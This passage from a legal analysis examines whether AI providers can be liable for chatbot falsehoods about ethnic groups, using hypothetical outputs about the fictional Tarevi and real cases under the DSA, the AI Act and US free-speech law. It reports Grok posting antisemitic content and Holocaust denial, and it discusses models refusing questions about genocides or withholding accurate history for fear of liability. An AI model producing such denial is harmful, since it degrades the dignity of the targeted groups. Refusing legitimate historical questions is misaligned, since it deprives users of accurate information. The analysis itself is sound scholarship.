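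Connecticut's law is closer to a vilification law. Section 53-37 of its General Statutes, enacted in 1917, makes it an offence to use an advertisement to ridicule a person or "class of persons", or hold them up to contempt, because of their race, religion or nationality. In 2019, police charged two University of Connecticut students under the section for shouting a racial slur, although no advertisement was involved. In *Cerame v. Lamont* (2023), the state's Supreme Court interpreted "advertisement" to mean only commercial advertising. It is uncertain whether the section is still in force in late 2026, and a prosecution would face a serious constitutional challenge.

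Under that reading, a tour company's poster that repeated output B to sell trips to Sarn Bridge might be an offence in Connecticut. The same sentence in a chatbot's answer would not be an offence unless the answer was part of an advertisement.

### The three test outputs

Output A, the denial of the Rwandan genocide, would be good evidence against a provider that advertises reliable history, because the UN tribunal's judgments establish that the denial is false. An agency would still need to show that the model gives such answers regularly, or that the provider had no basis for its promise. If A came from a hidden instruction to present every atrocity as two-sided, the FTC's theory about steering would also apply. The Italian authority could act without such a promise if the provider had failed to warn users about false answers.

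The Tarevi, who suffer most from the accusation in output B, have no claim as consumers. A user who believes the accusation may have lost only part of a subscription fee. The best case would be against a provider that advertised its model as free from ethnic bias, if tests showed that the model accused the Tarevi far more often than their neighbours. A finding against the provider would give the Tarevi a public record that the accusation was false, but no compensation.

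Consumer law fits Output C, the wrong date of independence, better than the laws discussed so far, because an error can make a promise of accuracy false without insulting anyone. A single wrong date would not be enough, but if the model kept giving it in several languages and made similar errors about other small countries, an agency could challenge a claim that the model was reliable on world history. The provider could then settle by withdrawing the claim or adding a warning, without correcting the error, and schoolchildren could still get the answer that Tarevia was a province until 1991.

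## Do AI, platform and product liability rules require accuracy about groups?

Regulation could go further than consumer law by requiring providers to reduce their models' errors. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, searched EU law for such a requirement. They found no general requirement for chatbots, so they proposed one.

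### Careless speech and a duty of truth

Wachter and colleagues call the problem "careless speech". They mean an answer to a factual question that looks authoritative but is false or incomplete, relies on a single school of thought, gives no sign of uncertainty, or cites sources that don't support it. The answer need not insult anyone. Output C qualifies, and so do many of the softened accounts of atrocities that Ortu and colleagues found, which denial laws mostly don't cover.

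Wachter and colleagues think models can rewrite history in two ways. Models tend to repeat the accounts that appear most often in their training data, so minority accounts become rarer, and later models learn from the resulting text. Safeguards can also make a model refuse questions about a genocide, which hides the event from anyone who relies on the model.

Smaller peoples have fewer readers to catch such errors. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of the Scots Wikipedia, largely by replacing English words one at a time. When the researchers tried ChatGPT in January 2024, it treated Scots as accented English.

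EU law generally protects false statements unless they infringe someone's rights. Some professions and institutions, such as advertisers, scientists, schools and archives, have a duty to be truthful. Wachter and colleagues find the comparison with archives promising because people use chatbots to look up the past, but archive law does not cover chatbots. They also draw on a 2013 German ruling about a businessman whose name Google's autocomplete had linked with "fraud" and "Scientology". The court held that users expect such suggestions to have some basis, even though they only reflect what other people have typed. But Google had to act only after a complaint, and the case concerned the reputation of a named individual rather than a group.

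The proposed duty would require providers to minimise careless speech. They would have to align their models with established facts, use diverse and representative sources, report on how they do this, and consult local people on contentious subjects. No single company or public body would decide what is true.

One objection is that this would restrict providers' freedom to do business. Wachter and colleagues reply that EU law already allows such restrictions for purposes like public health, and that damage to shared knowledge is just as serious. Their precedents are much narrower, though. In one, the EU's Court of Justice allowed a ban on marketing wine as "easily digestible", a single claim about a single product. Wachter and colleagues also accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is careless. Such disagreement is tolerable if the duty concerns how a company builds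 and checks its model, but a serious problem if each careless answer leads to a fine.

The call for diverse sources could also backfire. A provider could defend output A as a balanced account of Rwanda, and the "local people" around Sarn Bridge would include the northern neighbour's nationalists. The duty would need to give more weight to court findings and good scholarship than to the number of competing views. The duty also leaves open who could sue. The Tarevi might benefit mainly from the reports, which would at least show whether a provider had checked its answers about them.

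### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires the model's answers to be true. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

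Harm to a group could be a systemic risk under the act, which defines the term to include foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, if that harm can spread at scale. The preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination that endanger "individuals, communities or societies". A popular model that regularly generated accusations of mass murder against the Tarevi would seem to qualify.

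However, the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider could argue that small models also produce old slanders, often more frequently. In Ortu and colleagues' tests, the small Mistral-7B performed worst.

The voluntary code of practice that many providers use to show compliance also gives groups little help. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but they make the first judgment about which ones matter. A provider could probably defend an assessment that never mentioned false claims about a group's history.

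The act requires accuracy from "high-risk" systems. These include software that marks pupils' history exams, but usually not a chatbot that only answers their questions.

The act gives an injured party little in any case. In the publisher's case against Google, LG München I concluded that the AI Act did not apply. The court explained that the rules in force offered only a complaint to the market surveillance authority, the public body that supervises AI products. The act leaves other legal remedies intact, so the publisher could still win under German civil law. The Tarevi have no such civil claim. Their association could complain to the authority, since a complainant need not have suffered an injury, but it would have to identify a duty that the provider had breached, and it could not demand damages or a correction.

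### The Digital Services Act

Besides providing a safe harbour, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services each year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights such as human dignity and non-discrimination. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

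These duties can cover lawful falsehoods, because content can create a risk of discrimination without being illegal. They also suit systematic errors. In January 2026, Commission official Prabhat Agarwal told members of the European Parliament that the DSA regulates platforms' systems and processes, not individual content (Andrews, *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*). He said a removal order from a national authority is faster for a single illegal post.

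#### Which chatbots it covers

In 2024, Wachter and colleagues doubted that the DSA would apply to companies like OpenAI, because their models create content rather than just host or transmit it. But on 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, giving OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated under the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

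The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that many conversations involve no web search, but they argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system". A pupil who asks about Sarn Bridge may not notice whether ChatGPT searched the web, so it would be odd if her protection depended on that.

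The designation could also make it easier to gather evidence. Approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and those without approval will still have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using the approved route to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm news publishers. A similar project could measure how often users receive false accusations against ethnic groups. Chatbots with fewer users remain outside these rules unless they are part of a larger service.

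#### Grok and the Commission

Grok is part of such a service because X is a designated platform. The Commission confirmed in July 2025 that it was in contact with X about Grok's antisemitic posts, according to Euronews' *EU Commission talking to X about Grok’s antisemitic comments* (2025). On 19 September, it sent X a request for information that covered those posts, IT-Online reports. *EU looking into X's AI chatbot over 'appalling' Holocaust denial reports* (Newman, 2025) reports that the Commission contacted X again in November about the denial of the gas chambers at Auschwitz, which a spokesperson called "appalling".

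The European Commission opened its formal investigation on 26 January 2026 to determine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including the spread of illegal content. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives sexual images as its example and does not mention the Holocaust. However, Politis' *EU Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over AI Tool Grok* reports that a spokesperson cited antisemitic content when explaining the decision to investigate. Holocaust denial is illegal in France and Germany, so the Commission could consider it, but might decide the case on the images alone.

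In early December 2026, the investigation was still open. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a possible risk. She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If she is right, the Commission can find a breach by showing that the assessment is missing, without ruling on what happened at Auschwitz or on any other historical question.

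That advantage would disappear once X included Grok in its reports, because the Commission would then have to judge the quality of the assessment. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A company that reaches that conclusion about such material could easily do the same for errors about Tarevia. Vergnolle also asks what to expect on more contested content if the Commission fails when the illegality is so clear. The Commission fined X in December 2025, but over other matters, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026).

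### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from defects, even if it was not at fault. A claimant would therefore not have to show what anyone at the company knew.

However, only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

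- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, with exceptions such as property used only for work
- the loss or corruption of data not used for work.

Compensation can also cover pain and suffering resulting from one of these kinds of damage, if national law allows it. The preamble states that discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves trigger liability. Unless it makes at least one of them ill, an insult to the dignity of 300,000 people is therefore outside the directive, however serious it is.

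A survivor of the Rwandan genocide could read output A and suffer a relapse of post-traumatic stress disorder, which her doctor diagnoses. That kind of injury qualifies, but she would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the relapse.

The provider could also argue that the survivor's complaint is about information, not a product. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble says that information is not a product. The survivor could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the denial. It is unclear which argument would win.

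A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI. Wachter and colleagues doubted that it would help with careless speech, which rarely causes a concrete injury to one person. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. Personal data means information about an identified or identifiable living person. The law gives individuals some control over what others record about them, which neither the dead nor a people as a whole can exercise. The Munich publisher could not use the GDPR either, because a company is not a natural person.

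A falsehood about a people can become personal data if someone applies it to an individual. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot whether a named Tarevi applicant is trustworthy, and it replies that her family probably helped cover up the massacre. She could demand a correction, but it would cover only the answer about her, and the next Tarevi applicant would have to complain separately.

### Claims by associations

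Since June 2023, the EU's Representative Actions Directive has allowed approved organisations to sue businesses on behalf of consumers. An organisation seeking an injunction does not have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the business was negligent. Organisations can also claim refunds or compensation for consumers.

The directive covers breaches of listed EU laws, including those on unfair commercial practices, the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act. It creates no duty of accuracy of its own. A consumer association could use it against a provider that falsely advertised reliable history answers. The association might also try to sue a large search engine that had never assessed the risk of false accusations against ethnic groups, though that claim would be more experimental.

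To sue in another member state, an organisation must show that its purpose includes protecting consumers. A Tarevi cultural society might need to partner with a consumer association, and any compensation would again go to the chatbot's users.

### What international law requires

International law comes closer to recognising that a people can be wronged collectively. Article 4 of the 1965 convention on racial discrimination requires states to outlaw both spreading ideas based on racial superiority or hatred and inciting racial discrimination or violence. The United States ratified the convention with a reservation that protects free speech.

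The convention binds states, so the Tarevi cannot use it to sue a provider, but they may be able to complain about a state that fails to act. In 2009, Thilo Sarrazin, a former Berlin finance minister, made derogatory remarks about Turks and Arabs in a magazine interview. Prosecutors closed the case, and an association of Turks in Berlin complained to the UN committee that monitors the convention. In 2013, the committee accepted the association's right to complain on the group's behalf and found that Germany had failed to investigate effectively. The committee's findings are not legally binding.

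Article 4 would still cover few of the errors models make about peoples. The committee has advised states to punish genocide denial only when it clearly incites racial hatred or violence.

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, is the only one of these instruments that directly mentions a people's history. Under Article 15, education and public information should appropriately reflect the dignity and diversity of indigenous peoples' cultures and histories. States should also combat prejudice, in consultation with the peoples concerned. A chatbot that millions of people use to learn about the past seems to be a source of public information.

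But the declaration is not a treaty, and it is addressed mainly to states. People can cite it to persuade companies, and legislatures can use it as a guide. Canada, for example, passed a law in 2021 committing the federal government to make its laws consistent with the declaration. If a Canadian school authority were choosing an AI tutor, an indigenous nation could reasonably cite Article 15 and ask to check the tutor's answers first. The article does not help peoples who aren't indigenous.

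### Accuracy as a condition of sale

A government can also require accuracy in the AI systems it buys. In July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful about factual questions, to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires ideological neutrality. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts.

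If a provider breaches such a contract and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the provider for removing the system. This could give a company a strong reason to correct its model, and a correction made for the government might reach ordinary users too.

However, only the agency can enforce the contract. The order gives outsiders no rights, so the Tarevi could write to the agency but could not make it act. The order also sets no maximum error rate, unlike China's national standard. An administration would probably pay more attention to errors that offend its supporters than to a wrong date in Tarevia's history. The order's examples include an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founding fathers when asked for pictures of them.

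### The three test outputs

Output A, the denial of the Rwandan genocide, is most likely to matter under the DSA if Grok posts it publicly. French law may make the post illegal, and X must assess the risk of spreading illegal content even if prosecutors never find anyone who had the necessary intent. If ChatGPT gave the same answer in a private chat, a regulator would have to rely on the risk to dignity and non-discrimination.

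Output B, the accusation against the Tarevi, is a better example of discrimination risk, because people who believe it may treat living Tarevi worse. An association could send the Commission its expert's 1,000 answers and ask whether the provider had ever tested for such errors. The Commission could order improvements, but it would not have to open a case or compensate anyone.

Output C, the wrong date of independence, is not clearly a systemic risk under either the AI Act or the DSA. The best argument that it is one would be that the northern neighbour had planted the date across the web, since the DSA requires companies to consider deliberate manipulation of their services. An innocent error would probably fall outside both laws. The American purchasing rules mention historical accuracy, so C might breach a federal contract if a US agency's chatbot kept repeating it and the agency complained.

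## Does freedom of expression rule out such liability?

A law that made providers liable for false statements about peoples would face a constitutional challenge in most democracies. Courts in the United States would probably strike it down, although the Supreme Court upheld a law of this kind in 1952 and has never overruled that decision. European courts would be more likely to uphold it, depending on the penalty and the harm.

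### The Chicago leaflets

In January 1950, Joseph Beauharnais, president of the White Circle League of America, sent volunteers to hand out leaflets in downtown Chicago. The leaflets associated Black people with rape, robbery and marijuana, and urged white people to unite against them. A 1917 Illinois law made it an offence to portray people of any race or religion as criminal or lacking in virtue in a way that exposed them to contempt. A jury convicted Beauharnais, and the court fined him $200.

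The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952) by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that the Constitution had never protected libel. If a state could punish someone for falsely calling one man a rapist, it could punish the same accusation against a defined group, unless the law had nothing to do with the state's peace and well-being. Illinois had a long history of race riots, so the connection was plausible. He also thought that a man's job and dignity might depend as much on his racial group's reputation as on his own merits. A Tarevi tenant whose landlord believes output B could make the same argument.

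### Four cases that undercut the ruling

*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) rejected Frankfurter's premise. L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had won $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement that supported the civil rights movement and got some details wrong. The Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that the First Amendment limits libel law and that a public official must prove actual malice. It also held that Alabama could not treat criticism of the police as a libel of Sullivan, who supervised them but was not named in the advertisement. The rule that a statement must refer to the claimant therefore has some constitutional force, and a legislature might not be free to abolish it.

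In 1977, a small Nazi party planned to march in Skokie, a Chicago suburb where up to several thousand Holocaust survivors lived. The village banned material that promoted racial or religious hatred and cited *Beauharnais* in its defence. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in *Collin v. Smith* (Pell, 1978). It reasoned that Frankfurter's argument in *Beauharnais* had depended on the danger of violence, which Skokie said it did not fear. It also doubted, as other judges had, that *Beauharnais* "remains good law at all" after the later libel cases. The Supreme Court refused to suspend the ruling. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented in *Smith v. Collin* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1978), pointing out that *Beauharnais* had never been overruled or formally limited.

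*R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) began when a teenager burned a cross in a Black family's yard. A city can ban "fighting words", meaning face-to-face insults likely to provoke violence. St. Paul had banned only those that caused anger on grounds such as race or religion, and the Supreme Court struck the ordinance down. Justia's *Government Restraint of Content of Expression* quotes the Court's objection to "special prohibitions" on speakers who address "disfavored subjects".

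The most important case for outputs A and C is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. A federal law made such lies a crime, and the Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected any general exception to the First Amendment for false statements. With such an exception, he wrote, the government could compile a list of subjects on which it would punish falsehoods.

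The other five justices were more willing to let the state punish some lies, but not lies about history. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed with the three dissenters that laws against false statements about history, religion or the social sciences risk suppressing true ones. The dissenters thought it dangerous to let the state decide what is true in these fields, even where scholars widely agree.

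### What a group libel law would now have to survive

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Beauharnais v. Illinois and Libel of Racial, Religious, Etc. Groups*, a post on an American law blog, sets out how these and related rulings would apply to a new law. Such a law would have to meet at least four conditions:

- It could punish only falsehoods that the speaker knew to be false or probably false.
- Truth would have to be a complete defence. The Illinois law also demanded good motives.
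- The prosecutor or claimant would have to prove that the statement was false.
- It could not single out libels about race or religion, because of *R.A.V.*

A legislature could try to meet the last condition by protecting every group, including political parties and professions. But such a law would ban libelling a party, which Beauharnais's supporters had warned could easily follow from a ban on libelling a race.

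Even a law that met all four conditions would face a challenge under *Alvarez*. A lawyer for the Tarevi could argue that output B is a checkable claim about one bridge in one year, closer to a claim about a medal than to a theory of history. That argument might work if the records were clear, but it would not help defend a law against output A, which is a claim about history on any reading. A law against output C would be even harder to defend, because there is no reputation to protect.

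American law still allows some claims. A Tarevi whom a chatbot accuses of murder by name can sue for defamation. Consumer cases also have a stronger legal basis, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud or misleading advertising. An agency can therefore punish a false claim of "97% accurate" without controlling what the chatbot writes about Sarn Bridge. The constitutional problem becomes much harder if the agency decides which answers count as truthful. Critics fear the FTC's proposed policy would have it do that.

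### Are AI outputs speech at all?

These cases all involved human speakers. If AI outputs are not speech in the constitutional sense, a state could regulate them much more freely.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with a companion chatbot. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the words were speech. She said the company had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining why words that a model strings together express anything.

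Conway relied on a concurring opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barrett had asked whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice if they tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts qualify. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls Conway's answer unfortunate. Barrett's example also differs from a chatbot because it involves removing other people's words rather than writing new ones.

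The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Dobson Santiago (2026) points out in *The Listener’s First Amendment* that the Georgia court in *Walters* applied actual malice, a First Amendment rule, to ChatGPT's output without asking whether that output was speech. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects platforms when they block speech but not when they recommend it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly disagrees with the decision. The court did not decide whether the First Amendment protects chatbot answers. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a dispute over OpenAI's First Amendment defence in a case about a shooting at Florida State University.

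#### The developer's expression

Developers make choices that look expressive. At a panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of the industry group NetChoice gave examples such as whether a model has a sense of humour and how firmly it corrects a user. Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC told the same panel that some of what developers do is expressive and much of it is not.

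Output B seems to belong in Iorio's second category, since nobody at the company meant to accuse the Tarevi. A provider that claimed the accusation as its own expression would also weaken its other defences, because it could hardly then argue that the words came from someone else, as Section 230 requires, or that the user was the real author.

#### The user's right to receive information

An argument based on users' rights avoids this difficulty. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, even though the foreign governments that sent it may have had no First Amendment rights. Dobson Santiago applies the same reasoning to chatbots. A federal appeals court once refused to hear a free speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat, but the court did not decide whether people had a right to hear the cat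 speak.

The best reason to accept this protection is what a government could do without it. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the free speech lawyer Becca Branum warns that a state could require chatbots to recognise only two genders, or only marriages between people of the same race. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) similarly warns of governments "rewriting the past". A power that let Ohio compel the right answer about Sarn Bridge would also let Texas compel a wrong one.

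#### Neither

A technology law clinic at the University of Colorado (TLPC) argued the opposite in a brief in *Garcia*. It said that a model's text has no human intent or expressive purpose behind it, because statistical methods produce it. It added that copyright law denies protection to works without a human author, and that treating outputs as speech would stop courts and legislatures from dealing with the harms those outputs cause.

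The comparison with copyright is weak, because copyright exists largely to reward authors, whereas free speech also serves readers. The worry about harm is more serious. Dobson Santiago tries to address it by separating a product's design from the ideas it communicates, so that a claim over missing age checks could go ahead. He admits that the two are often the same in a chatbot. They are hard to separate in the Tarevi's case, because their complaint is about what the model writes.

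Users' rights seem likely to prevail for answers about history and politics, but they do not make every output lawful. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* accepts that people can sue over false and harmful statements about themselves. A user also has little interest in receiving a false accusation that she cannot recognise as false. She has a stronger interest in the accurate answers that a provider might withhold for fear of liability.

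### The philosophical dispute

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has made the best-known case for laws against group libel. In his view, hate speech attacks its targets' standing as equal members of society. People in a decent society can go to work or send their children to school without wondering whether others will treat them as outcasts. Waldron calls this assurance a public good, because everyone helps to provide it and everyone benefits. A poster that calls a minority murderers damages that assurance even if nobody believes the claim, because it signals to members of the minority that they cannot count on their neighbours. The New York Review of Books quotes Waldron as saying it is "unlikely" that such laws will ever pass constitutional muster in America.

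Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, objected that these laws undermine the legitimacy of other laws. He argued that a majority may fairly make racists obey a law against housing discrimination only if the racists were free to speak against it. In *Reply to Jeremy Waldron*, he wrote that a ban on hate speech leaves "a deficit in legitimacy". Waldron replied, in a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces, that if Dworkin were right, police in Britain could not arrest skinheads who beat up a Muslim taxi driver, because Britain has hate speech laws. Dworkin answered that legitimacy comes in degrees. This answers the taxi driver example but weakens his objection, because a ban on the vilest expressions of a view still leaves people free to argue for it in milder words, so the deficit may be very small.

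C. Edwin Baker, an American law professor, based his defence of free speech on autonomy. He argued that people show who they are and what they value when they speak, and that a state that respects them as persons must let them do so, even if their values are racist. Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, is more concerned with enforcement. In *HATE* (2018), she argues that vague laws let officials choose whom to target, and that officials often choose minorities and critics of the government.

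#### When the speaker is a product

Baker's argument does not apply to output B, because a chatbot has no values to disclose and its provider is selling a service. Baker argued that commercial speech does not deserve this protection, because the market, rather than anyone's convictions, determines what a business says.

Dworkin's argument is nearly as weak here. The legitimacy of enforcing a housing law doesn't depend on whether a chatbot could speak against it, and correcting the chatbot's answer silences no voter. Both Baker's and Dworkin's arguments are somewhat stronger when a person uses a model to express her own view. If she asks for help with a pamphlet against a law that favours the Tarevi, and the provider refuses for fear of liability, the refusal hinders expression that Baker and Dworkin would both protect. The three test outputs answer ordinary questions, so they don't raise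 this problem.

Strossen's argument is about the officials who enforce the law, so it applies at least as strongly to AI as to people. A prosecutor who silences one columnist leaves the others free to write, but an order against a large AI provider could change the answer that millions of people get.

Waldron's argument is also harder to apply to some AI outputs. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Harm in Hate Speech*, he describes group defamation as something people do "in public, with a public orientation". A post by Grok meets that description, but a private answer does not. A Tarevi who reads output B learns that a program is wrong, which is less frightening than learning that her neighbours despise her. But if she knows that anyone who asks about her people may get the same answer, she has reason to wonder whether her landlord has read it. The harm from private answers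 therefore depends on how often the model repeats the accusation, and Waldron's argument supports liability for systematic errors much better than for isolated ones.

### Four practical objections

#### Courts should not settle history

The five justices in *Alvarez* who singled out history had good reason to worry, because judges have no special training in history and courts can't revise a judgment every time an archive opens.

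But courts can often judge how someone handled the evidence without ruling on the past itself. In 2000, the writer David Irving lost a libel case in London against the historian Deborah Lipstadt, who had called him a Holocaust denier. The judge, Charles Gray, asked whether Irving had treated the evidence as a fair-minded historian would, and found that he had deliberately distorted it. Gray said it was not his task to find out what had happened under the Nazis. A court could similarly ask whether any reliable source supports output B, and it would find none, without having to settle the region's history.

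This approach works less well when unreliable sources are plentiful, because somebody must still decide which sources to trust. It also depends on independent courts. The objection is persuasive against laws that require one official account and against legal claims over real scholarly disputes, but much less so against a legal claim over an invented massacre.

#### Minorities become defendants

Two of the dissenters in *Beauharnais* predicted that group libel laws would harm the people they were meant to help. Justice Hugo Black wrote that other states could use such a law to jail people who argued for equality. Teaching American History's *Beauharnais v. Illinois* quotes Justice William Douglas, who imagined a court trying a Black man for denouncing lynching in heated terms. Later cases give the fear some support. Sullivan sued four Black ministers as well as the newspaper, and in 1967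 a British court jailed the Black activist Michael X under a new law against inciting racial hatred.

The defendant here would be a technology company, so nobody would go to prison for denouncing lynching. The danger to minorities is that providers may suppress accurate accounts of crimes against them. Suppose soldiers from the northern neighbour killed Tarevi civilians in 1992, and a chatbot accurately describes the killings. An association of northern patriots could bring the same claim that the Tarevi want to bring over B. The provider could defend itself by proving the account true, but it has no stake in Tarevi history and might find it cheaper to stop the chatbot from discussing the killings. A law that required the claimant to prove falsity would discourage such suits, though it would also make the Tarevi's own case more expensive.

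#### Fear of liability suppresses true statements

This objection is stronger for AI providers than for newspapers because each AI answer earns little relative to its legal risk. Suppose a provider earns one cent from an accurate answer about a disputed massacre, and one such answer in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit that costs $50,000 to defend. The expected legal cost is 50 cents per answer, so the provider would lose money on the subject even if it won every case.

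American courts have sometimes assumed that commercial speech is hard to deter, because businesses need to advertise. A provider does need to answer questions, but it can do without the ones about Sarn Bridge. (Whether providers really withdraw answers in this way is a question for evidence about how they behave.)

The size of the effect depends on how the law is written. Strict liability with damages for every member of a people would give providers a strong incentive to refuse to answer questions about groups. That incentive would be much weaker if liability began only after the provider had received a documented complaint and failed to act, and if the usual remedy were a correction. The fault requirement in *Sullivan* is likewise meant to leave room for honest mistakes. Some accurate answers would probably still disappear, because a company that receives a complaint may block the topic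 without checking whether the complaint is right.

#### Counter-speech suffices

Kennedy wrote in *Alvarez* that "the remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true." That remedy worked in Alvarez's case. People mocked him online, the press reported his lie, and a colleague on the water board called for his resignation. Breyer suggested that a public register of medals would expose other impostors.

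The Auschwitz Memorial also replied publicly to Grok's post about Auschwitz. But the Tarevi cannot reply in this way to a chatbot's private answer, because they do not know who received it. A user who checks with a second chatbot may get the same error.

The Tarevi could try to correct the model instead of its users. If they publish a well-sourced account of Sarn Bridge, a chatbot that searches the web may find it, and later models may learn from it. This is worth doing and restricts nobody's speech, but it is slow and uncertain, and it does nothing for people who have already read the accusation.

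Only the provider can reliably reach those people, and only if it has kept the conversations. It could search its records for them and show them a correction the next time they log in, though the search would raise privacy concerns. American courts might not let a state require this. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had attacked. A provider would argue that a compulsory correction is no different. The state could answer that *Tornillo* protected editors' judgment, and that no editor chose output B.

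Public counter-speech is therefore a poor substitute for correcting answers given in private. Kennedy would still have required proof that unanswered falsehoods do real damage, but nobody has yet measured how many people receive such accusations or what they do afterwards.

### How European review differs

American courts usually begin by asking what kind of speech a law restricts. If the law targets speech because of its content, and the speech is not in an unprotected category such as fraud or incitement, courts presume the law invalid. The government must then show that it has a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it. Justice Kennedy explicitly refused to weigh the costs and benefits of each kind of speech anew.

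The European Court of Human Rights makes such weighing part of its ordinary test. Article 10 of the European Convention protects free expression but allows restrictions for certain purposes, including protecting other people's reputation and rights. The court asks whether a clear law authorised the restriction, whether it pursued one of those purposes, and whether it was "necessary in a democratic society". To answer the last question, the court considers how pressing the need was, how severe the penalty was and whether the national courts gave good reasons. It also leaves governments some room to judge local conditions. Breyer's approach in *Alvarez* is fairly close to this method, and he mentioned "proportionality" as one of its names.

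When the European Court of Human Rights weighs freedom of expression against other rights, a group's reputation can count. In *Aksu v. Turkey* (2012), a man of Roma origin complained about a book and dictionaries that he considered insulting to Roma. He lost, but the court accepted that negative stereotypes of an ethnic group, beyond a certain level, can affect its members' sense of identity and so their private lives. In *Behar and Gutman v. Bulgaria* (2021), two Jewish women had asked Bulgarian courts to make a politician apologise for antisemitic statements that did not name them. The Bulgarian courts refused, and the European Court found that they had failed to protect the women's private lives. It considered how vulnerable the group was, what the politician had said and how many people his words could reach.

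A Tarevi claimant could rely on these rulings to ask for an order correcting output B. The accusation is serious, it could reach a large audience, and a correction would be a small burden on the provider. The provider would reply that *Behar and Gutman* concerned deliberate abuse by a politician, whereas its model made a mistake. That reply would be a stronger argument against damages than against a correction, and it would make it almost impossible to justify imprisoning a manager who knew nothing about the error.

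Output A would require a more careful balance, because the court strongly protects debate about history, as in *Perinçek*. Output C threatens nobody's dignity, so a government would need some other purpose that the Convention recognises to compel a correction, and national pride is not one.

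## Can a ruling be enforced?

Suppose a court accepts the Tarevi's claim and orders the provider to stop repeating output B. The provider is probably an American company, and the people who believe the accusation may live anywhere. The order is useful only if the court has power over the provider and the provider can control what its model writes.

### Finding a court

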